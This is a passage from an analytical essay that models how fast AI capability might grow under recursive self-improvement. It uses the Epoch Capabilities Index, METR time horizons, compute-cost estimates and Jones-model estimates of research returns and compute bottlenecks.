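An AI at level 10 would then improve by 2.3 levels a year, one at level 100 by 4.6, and one at level 1,000 by 6.9. This amounts to an exponent p in the growth equation that keeps shrinking, from 0.43 at level 10 to 0.14 at level 1,000. Over a long time T, intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, only slightly faster than a straight line.

Felten, who had studied complexity theory, found this "very plausible" but said that nobody could know for sure. That answers Good's claim of certainty, but it is much weaker as a forecast of nearly linear progress, because such a forecast depends on two choices of scale.

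Elo ratings measure skill on a logarithmic scale, so, as in Ord's chess example, the same record is exponential if one plots strength instead of rating. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of computing power adds 70 rating points. Strength then rises by about 50% per doubling, or as the 0.58th power of computing power. If an AI's rate of progress followed its strength as a designer rather than its rating, p would be 0.58, and intelligence would grow roughly as the 2.4th power of time. That is much faster than linear, but still far from an explosion, which would need more than 120 points per doubling.

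Felten also assumed that a given amount of design skill adds a fixed amount to intelligence. If it instead adds a fixed percentage, the rate of progress becomes *I* × log *I*, and growth is doubly exponential. Progress in chess is not evidence for either assumption, because chess programs don't design their successors.

Which scale is appropriate depends on what someone cares about. Against a fixed opponent, a player who gains a 400-point lead goes from winning half of decisive games to winning about 91%, while the next 400 points add only another 8 percentage points. Someone who cares about beating that opponent will see steeply diminishing returns, but someone who cares about solving positions that only a much stronger player can solve may not.

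### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most AI tests are useful for only a year or two. Weak models fail every question, strong models later answer nearly all of them, and researchers move on to a harder test whose scores they can't compare with the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to put scores from different tests on one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

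The method gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and assumes that they determine the model's score through an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is high if a test's questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing the test to passing it. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the actual scores. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and left out models with results on three tests or fewer. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

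With a slope of 1, a model scores 73% when it is one unit above a test's difficulty, 88% at two units above, and 95% at three. Each unit multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 2.7. The ECI is therefore a logarithmic scale like Elo, with tests in place of opponents, and linear growth in the ECI means exponential growth in that ratio.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has an arbitrary unit size and zero point. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capability, the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean 15% more intelligence than a score of 130, just as 30°C isn't twice as hot as 15°C. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI, so a 14-point gain multiplies capability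 by more than a million. They note that this choice doesn't affect their estimate of how strongly AI improvements feed back into research, because the units cancel out.

It is harder to settle whether equal gaps on the ECI are equally significant. Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a given capability score means, and suggest thinking in terms of jumps between familiar models, such as from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A single score also hides differences in skill. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the method predicted on a programming test and worse on one that used images. Scores also depend on the choice of tests. The collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a test, its difficulty is hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues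 think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

Still, the scale isn't entirely arbitrary. The method uses no information about release dates or computing power, yet its capability scores rise roughly linearly with time and with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. This regularity makes the ECI convenient for forecasting, but it doesn't imply that each point brings the same increase in economic value or in the ability to do AI research.

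### The index from 2023 to November 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year. Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI fitted both trend lines using data from 1 September 2026.

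| Record-setting model | Release | ECI | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

Up to June 2026, a straight line fits these scores very well. The last row, from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, was not part of the fit. Claude Fable 5.2 scored six points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. That score is only just consistent with the old trend, since Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record at that date was about 164 to 174.

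The last two rows give a pace of about 28 points a year, twice the trend, but a line through two points is unreliable. Scores also rose quickly between o1-mini and o1, at 23 points a year, then at only 11 or 12 a year from o1 to GPT-5, and the longer trend barely changed. One record at the edge of the range is a reason to watch the next few, but it is not yet good evidence that progress has sped up.

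### The same progress in hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model can do, using a procedure explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human two hours, though it usually finishes much faster.

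METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 (March 2023), 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Measured in minutes, progress accelerated sharply, with a gain of about two hours in the first 25 months and more than three hours in the next seven. But the time horizon doubled about every five months in both periods. Epoch AI therefore takes the logarithm of the time horizon to put progress on a roughly linear scale.

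The two measures also agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Converted to ECI points, their formula makes the time horizon about 17% longer for each point. If the ECI rose 14 points a year, the time horizon would grow almost ninefold annually, doubling about every four months. So linear growth on the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon can describe the same progress.

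The doubling time may have fallen, which would mean progress has accelerated even on the logarithmic scale. METR gives doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, or annual growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold. But part of this fall comes from a change in METR's set of tasks. With the earlier set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new set lowered GPT-4's time horizon by a third or more and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

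Equal multiples of time may not be equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models' time horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so they probably rose faster in those years than the models' ability did. This could not explain fast growth after early 2025, when the doublings should have been harder.

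Uncertainty about human times affects the estimated time horizons much more than their doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no human successes. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of such an error, which is that METR may have given its longer tasks to more skilled people.

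The larger difficulty is that too few tasks are long enough to test recent models. METR's 2026 set had 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. By May, METR was warning that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

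In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

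Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this result is directly relevant to recursive self-improvement. Developers can train models by trial and error on programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but there is no similarly quick way to check whether a research direction is a good choice. Models could therefore improve along a steep line on programming tasks while improving much more slowly at the parts of research that depend on judgment.

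### Why a time horizon could become infinite

A linear fall in an AI's error rate could make its time horizon infinite, without anything about the AI becoming unlimited. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. Suppose an AI makes fatal mistakes at random, averaging 10 per 100 hours of work, measured by how long the work would take a human. Its time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, is then about 7 hours. If developers reduce the rate by 2 mistakes per 100 hours each year, the time horizon rises from 7 hours to 9, 12, 17 and 35, then becomes infinite in the fifth year, when the error rate reaches zero.

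An AI with an infinite time horizon could do the kind of tasks METR tests, at any length, without failing. Ord notes that it might still be unable to learn continually, learn from few examples or be creative, and that another AI might do harder tasks with much less computation. An infinite time horizon also would not shorten the time between AI generations, because a time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can handle, not how fast it works.

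Comparisons with people can produce the same effect sooner, because humans also fail more often as tasks get longer. One can define the time horizon as the task length at which an AI does only as well as a human. If the AI's success rate starts higher and falls no faster than the human rate, the two curves never cross and the horizon is infinite. The discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* treats a vertical asymptote of this kind as plausible and suggests that Claude 4.5 had roughly reached the human rate of decline. A figure like 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, reflects the nearly parallel curves more than it reflects Claude's abilities.

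### What has paid for the straight line

AI companies rapidly increased their effort to achieve steady progress. Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) reported estimates that the computing power used for training had grown fourfold a year, while better algorithms had cut the amount needed for a given result to about a third each year. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, had therefore grown about 12-fold a year. Training compute rose about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and about 70-fold again from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

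More recent figures for chips and staff are similar. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that staff numbers at leading AI companies, including people who do no research, grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, and that Anthropic's spending on computing was rising fourfold a year. Nobody outside the companies has good figures for the training compute of individual models since 2024, so the estimate that it grows fourfold a year may be out of date.

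Ord's paradox is that AI has progressed impressively per year but poorly per unit of resources. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a graph showing the model's accuracy on hard school mathematics problems rising along a line as computing power increased on a logarithmic scale. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore took several times as much computing power as the one before. The same was true of the computing power that o1 used while answering.

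Earlier measurements of language models showed a similar pattern. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, halving a model's error at predicting text took about a million times as much computing power. If accuracy is the inverse of that error, the computing power required rises as roughly the 20th power of accuracy, so improving accuracy by 1% takes 22% more computing power. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed at every level of accuracy, but Ord argues that they haven't made it rise less steeply.

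Ord does not conclude that scaling was a mistake. Companies could afford to increase their spending many times over, and the value of AI may rise much faster than its test scores. A small gain in accuracy could be worth a great deal if it makes a system reliable enough to sell. This is another reason not to assume that linear progress in measured capability means linear growth in economic value.

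### The compute cost of one ECI point

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate from Epoch AI's work that the ECI rises by 6.5 points each time effective compute is multiplied by e (about 2.72). At that rate, doubling effective compute adds 4.5 points and increasing it tenfold adds 15. Each point requires about 17% more effective compute than the last, because e^(1/6.5) is about 1.17.

Those increases compound to a factor of 8.6 over 14 points, so linear progress of 14 points a year requires effective compute to grow 8.6-fold each year. From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, 21 months later, the total increase would be about 53-fold. Ord's estimate of 12-fold annual growth would give about 16 points a year, 9 from extra computing power and 7 from better algorithms. This is close to the observed 14, given how rough the figures are.

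The 6.5-point figure rests on old data, though. Isolating the effect of computing power requires models that differ in size but are otherwise built the same way. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The newest came out in July 2024, before the first reasoning model. The average across the three families, converted to today's scale, is about 4 points rather than 6.5.

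Epoch AI's current scores allow a rough check. The largest Llama 2 model has ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) as the smallest and took about ten times as much computation to train. It scores 15.2 points higher, or 6.6 points for each increase in computation by a factor of e. In the Llama 3.1 family, a roughly 50-fold increase in computation brought only 13.6 points, or 3.5 per factor of e.

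| Basis of the estimate | ECI points per factor of e | Extra effective compute for one point | Annual growth needed for 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 6.5 | 17% | 8.6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, average of three families | 4.0 | 28% | 33-fold |
| Llama 2, current scores | 6.6 | 16% | 8.3-fold |
| Llama 3.1, current scores | 3.5 | 33% | 57-fold |

The lower figure for Llama 3.1 might mean that added computing power raises scores less as models improve, or it might be peculiar to that model family. Ho and colleagues could not explain it and trusted that family least. All four estimates also leave out the computing power that reasoning models use while answering, which is now an important way to raise scores. The annual requirement is therefore uncertain by a large factor, but in every row each point requires more computing power than the one before.

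### Rising difficulty behind a steady pace

The straight line on the ECI is evidence that difficulty has been rising. If every point had taken the same amount of work, a workforce that doubled or tripled each year should have produced two or three times as many points as the year before, but it produced about the same number. If research power grew only as fast as staff numbers, each point must have taken 5% to 8% more work than the last. If it grew as fast as the stock of chips, each point must have taken about 9% more.

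The 17% is higher than these percentages because it is the increase in effective compute, part of which companies buy. The 5% to 9% is a rough estimate of the increase in research work. As with chips, it would be too low if better tools had made researchers more productive, and too high if larger teams duplicated more work or if many of the new employees did no research.

However, the choice of scale can reverse the result. Measured in hours of human work, AI's gains have been growing about as fast as effective compute. If each ECI point requires 17% more effective compute and lengthens the time horizon by 17%, each extra hour requires as much additional compute as the last. With Ho and colleagues' average of 4 points, doubling the time horizon takes about three times as much effective compute, so each extra hour requires more than the last. Staff numbers grew more slowly than the time horizon,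 so each extra hour has required fewer additional staff.

With the time horizon doubling every four months and staff growing two- to threefold a year, each doubling took 26% to 44% more researcher time than the last, compared with 14% for doublings of transistor counts on computer chips. An AI that can handle a task twice as long is not necessarily twice as good a researcher, especially if it still can't design a useful evaluation, so there is little reason to think that research power rises in proportion to the time horizon. If it did, growth would be faster than exponential, because each doubling would have to take 100% more researcher time than the last to keep growth exponential.

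Self-improvement depends on how much each step adds to research power, whichever scale defines the step. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, with all outside inputs fixed, progress would speed up only if each ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. If AI added nothing to research and training compute stopped growing, progress would slow. Better algorithms alone, improving at the threefold annual rate that Ord reported, would add about 7 ECI points a year, and only if companies kept hiring researchers and buying chips for experiments.

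### What a change of slope can show

The line has already become steeper once. In its newer analysis, Epoch AI fits reasoning models separately from earlier ones and finds that scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the earlier ones. In a previous analysis, it looked for the date at which the trend changed, and found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. The two measures rely on different tests, so together they are better evidence than one alone, though both sets of tests consist largely of programming and other work that a computer can check.

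Simulations give some reason for caution about apparent accelerations. Ho and colleagues created artificial records in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of artificial records that contained none. On the real data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of the factor of two they required.

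The most likely cause of the change is a new method. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with reasoning models and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A new method can offer easy gains at first, as a new scientific field does, making each point easier to gain for a time. It can also use an input that companies had used less before, in this case computing power spent on answering. Both effects are possible without AI having contributed to the research.

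Over a long enough period, self-sustaining acceleration from a growing feedback loop should make the line steeper again and again, while a single change of method gives two straight lines with a corner between them. From September 2024 to June 2026, 13 successive records stayed close to one line. That is evidence against strong acceleration during that time, but it can't rule out a weak feedback loop, whose effect would be hard to see among errors of two or three points.

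The record score of 174 could mean that the trend has bent a second time, and scores from new models could soon test this. If the highest score keeps rising at the pace of the preceding five months, it will reach about 178 by the start of January 2027, above 176, the top of Epoch AI's 90% range for the old trend. Even that would not show why progress had sped up, because AI companies were also multiplying their spending on computing.

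## Statistical estimates of how fast AI research gets harder

AI companies have kept capability rising steadily by putting more and more people and chips into research. To predict what would happen if that investment levelled off and AI supplied the effort instead, forecasters need to know how much extra research each improvement takes. Most estimates use Jones's growth model, which economists first applied to the productivity of whole economies.

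### The Jones model applied to AI

Cunningham and colleagues apply the model to algorithmic efficiency, *A*, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the early language model GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so *A* rose about 2.5-fold a year. In the model, the growth rate of *A* depends on annual research effort, *E*, and on how high *A* already is:

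growth rate of *A* = θ × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace, λ again accounts for duplicated work, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 32% if λ is 0.4. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that the same team can achieve.

The return to research, r, is λ divided by β. Researchers rarely know either exponent, but they can estimate the ratio from two growth rates. Suppose efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate while effort also grows. The right-hand side of the equation then has to stay constant, so *E*^λ must grow exactly as fast as *A*^β. That gives:

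r = λ/β = growth rate of *A* ÷ growth rate of *E*

For example, if effort doubles every year and efficiency doubles every eight months, r is 1.5. When growth is steady, cumulative effort doubles as often as annual effort, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

### What r implies once AI does the research

Now suppose that AI takes over all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If AI becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so research effort grows in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *E* gives the growth exponent that Ord reported for this case, which can also be written in terms of r:

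p = 1 + λ − β = 1 + λ − λ/r

If λ is 1, *A* grows linearly when r is 0.5 (p = 0) and exponentially when r is 1 (p = 1). Each doubling of effective compute adds roughly the same number of ECI points, so exponential growth in *A* is linear growth on the ECI.

A forecast of linear progress could therefore mean an r of 0.5 or an r of 1, which would look very different. The table's starting pace comes from a scenario in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where efficiency doubles within a month when AI first does all the research, compared with about six months today. The table uses a λ of 1 and 6.5 ECI points per e-fold increase in efficiency.

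| r | p | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Efficiency after a year | ECI points in the first year | ECI points in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 times | 13-fold | 17 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 times | 46-fold | 25 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 4,096-fold | 54 | 54 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 times | Infinite after 3.4 months | – | – |

If efficiency grew linearly, the ECI would rise in the first year at close to its recent pace of 14 points a year, then slow sharply, because the same yearly gain would be a smaller and smaller share of the total. Even with an r of 0.7, which Forethought calls a "fizzle", progress would be very fast in the first year.

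Exponential growth requires an r of 1 whatever λ is, but the threshold for linear growth in *A* is λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 if λ is 1 and only 0.29 if λ is 0.4. Growth rates alone can be used to estimate r but not λ. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found this with data on the US economy, where research effort and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data were only about as useful as three for telling λ and β apart. Testing whether the efficiency of self-improving AI would grow linearly is therefore harder than testing whether it would grow faster than exponentially.

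### Estimates from chess to language models

Erdil and colleagues had their best data on Stockfish, a free chess program. They measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day, and converted gains in Elo rating into the increase in computing power that would have improved play by the same amount. Efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of daily tests grew 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but fitting the full model to 255 measurements from 2013 to 2024 gave 0.83.

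The shortcut can fail badly when effort has not been growing steadily for long. In the extreme case, a new team that never grows still doubles its cumulative work between the end of its first year and the end of its second. The shortcut would divide any progress the team makes by zero growth in effort, making r infinite.

The fitted values for chess were λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which make p about 0.92. If a program with those values did its own research, its efficiency would grow slightly more slowly than exponentially but much faster than linearly. The estimate is too uncertain to rule out an r above 1.

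For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues measured progress only by the average time efficiency took to double. They combined this with the number of people publishing papers in the field and loose assumptions about λ and β. For programs that solve a class of logic problems known as SAT, they estimated even the doubling time indirectly. An earlier study had found that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware, so Erdil and colleagues used the two-year doubling time of Moore's law.

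Forethought largely started from these estimates, then adjusted them. It allowed up to a doubling of r for improvements such as fine-tuning, whose gains multiply those from better training, and perhaps another doubling for new abilities that efficiency figures leave out. That gave a range of about 1 to 4, which it then lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments and an AI working on fixed chips would not. These adjustments are judgments, and they affect the result about as much as the data do. With λ at 1, the final range runs from exactly linear growth in efficiency to explosive growth.

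Several newer estimates also put r near or above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* both give estimates for computer vision, and the second also gives one for language models. Tadepalli compares the rate at which AI is getting cheaper to run with the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories. The ratio is barely above 1 because both rates are about 2.4- or 2.5-fold a year.

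| Source | What it measured | Central r | Range | p if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.8 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.3 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 1.7 |
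| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.5 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.1 |

Linear growth in efficiency is unlikely on these figures. No central estimate of r is near 0.5, and only about one in twenty of Tadepalli's simulations fall below it. Linear growth on the ECI requires an r of about 1, which is near the middle of several ranges, but r would have to stay almost exactly there.

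If λ is well below 1, an r above 1 also implies less acceleration than it seems to. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, assumes an r of 1.25 and a λ of 0.4. Those values give a p of 1.08, and the resulting growth is hard to distinguish from exponential growth over any short period.

The choice of whom to count as a researcher can change r a lot. Erdil and colleagues note that in a young field, a narrow count grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have more than doubled each year, while the world's supply of computer scientists has grown far more slowly. Forethought compared the median improvement across many families of algorithms, 28% a year, with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gave an r of 4, which Forethought regards as very unreliable.

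### How fast efficiency has grown

The largest disagreement is about how fast efficiency grows. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges and found that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

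For language models, the commonly cited figures run from about threefold to tenfold a year. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and others compared 231 models released from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing power needed for pretraining, the first and usually longest phase of training, halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. That estimate excludes fine-tuning and everything else developers do afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates for the whole process, 3.5-fold and tenfold. The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which is part of a newsletter for informal opinion.

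A model can also come to need less compute to run without needing less to train, and the compute needed to run it determines how many AI researchers fit on a fixed set of chips. Tadepalli's main source for this is an estimate based on the falling price of matching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with openly available models. With the effect of better hardware removed, efficiency rose 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate measures the right quantity, but it covers only a few models and less than two years.

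Cunningham and colleagues measure research effort by combining staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI research agents, each weighted by spending. Staff and chips have both grown about threefold a year, so threefold growth in efficiency makes r about 1. They use this value to estimate that each ECI point must raise research productivity by 15% for progress to speed up on its own.

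| Growth in efficiency each year | r if effort triples each year | Rise in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from companies' own reports that the actual rise is at most 9% per point. That is too low for self-sustaining acceleration if efficiency triples each year, but high enough if it grows tenfold. Their conclusion therefore depends on which of these two published growth rates they use.

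Effort may also have started to grow faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If total effort rose sharply as a result and efficiency did not grow correspondingly faster, r is now lower than the older data suggest.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these calculations use a single efficiency figure for each year's algorithms. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the size of an improvement can depend heavily on how much computing power a developer uses.

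Researchers trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, the tested changes reduced the computing power needed about eightfold. Adding published estimates for untested changes still left the total gain under 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study of 231 models implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Most of the missing gain came from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the scale of 2023 gives early Transformers a 352-fold advantage. Developers also learned to balance the size of a model against the amount of training text, which added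 a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Smaller changes bring the total to 3,360-fold, or growth of 2.1-fold a year. This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in the trend could change the total considerably.

Scale also makes the growth rate depend on which older design is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that all use the same modern design. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, although nobody has invented anything new. It doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because the modern design is twice as efficient as they are at every scale.

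An AI doing research on fixed chips would get none of this automatic growth. Tadepalli reports growth of about 9% a year from improvements that help equally at every scale. If effort triples each year, r would be 0.08, far too low even for linear growth in efficiency. This estimate is too pessimistic, because the Transformer saves a lot of computing power at any fixed large scale.

A fairer test holds computing power at the 2023 level and measures only the gains researchers made after the Transformer arrived in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues identify later gains of at most about tenfold by 2023, or less than 50% a year. If effort tripled annually, r would be about 0.34. Their reconstruction falls 6.5-fold short of the 22,000-fold estimate, and if that whole gap arose after 2017, r would be about 0.6. Across this range of r, if λ is 1, growth in efficiency would run from slowing to slightly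 faster than linear.

These figures leave out progress since 2023, including reasoning models, which by one estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues are equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found improvements suited to large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for different improvements, as university laboratories with small budgets already do.

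Finding better algorithms could take a lot of computing power. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to find and test.

### When experiments are the bottleneck

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. If copies of AI could make up for limited computing power by designing better experiments, research effort would keep growing even with a fixed supply of chips. If every advance needed a minimum number of large experiments, extra copies would soon make no difference, so effort would stop growing and the exponent would fall from 1 + λ − λ/r to 1 − λ/r. The table shows both cases with λ = 1.

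| r | Extra AI researchers can replace experiments | Experiments are a hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | p = 0: linear growth in efficiency | p = −1: slowing |
| 1 | p = 1: exponential | p = 0: linear |
| 2 | p = 1.5: explosive | p = 0.5: between linear and exponential |

A hard limit on experiments is thus one of the few assumptions under which the usual estimates of r lead to linear growth in efficiency. Progress measured on the ECI would then slow down. An explosion would require a negative β, meaning that ideas got easier to find. In that case, even a human team of fixed size would progress explosively.

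Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, either input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress, and at zero, extra researchers are useless without more experiments. The estimate relies on how companies changed their spending as chips became much cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024. A larger shift towards computing power would suggest that it replaces researchers more easily.

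Their simpler model, which counts raw computing power, gives an elasticity of 2.58. Their second model counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10, effectively zero. The results differ because the largest models grew so quickly. Computing power became cheaper, but experiments at close to that size became more expensive, and companies spent relatively more on them anyway.

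The data are too weak to choose between these models. They consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and many of the wages are guesses based on job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. If it changed, the second result could be badly wrong, because the assumption holds constant the number of frontier experiments a company could run.

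The disagreement is mostly about how large an experiment has to be. Forethought argues that better algorithms let experiments use less computing power, so an AI could run more of them on the same chips. Small experiments can also predict large results. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But in the second model, better algorithms don't allow more frontier experiments, because they also make the largest models more powerful, and a frontier experiment still takes the same share of the chips. Much therefore depends on whether AI can learn what it needs from small models, and Josephson's finding suggests that the most valuable improvements are the hardest to study that way.

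Even if computing power eventually limits progress, research could speed up a great deal first. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an online essay, works through a case in which the elasticity is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. After that, growth would follow the right-hand column of the table. The ratio of chips to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which casts doubt on very low elasticities for raw computing power. This history is weaker evidence about frontier experiments, because their cost rose as well.

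### Research tasks that AI cannot do

Human work can limit progress in a similar way. Tadepalli points out that in the standard Jones model, enough weak researchers can replace one brilliant one, so some number of first-year computing students could replace the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do.

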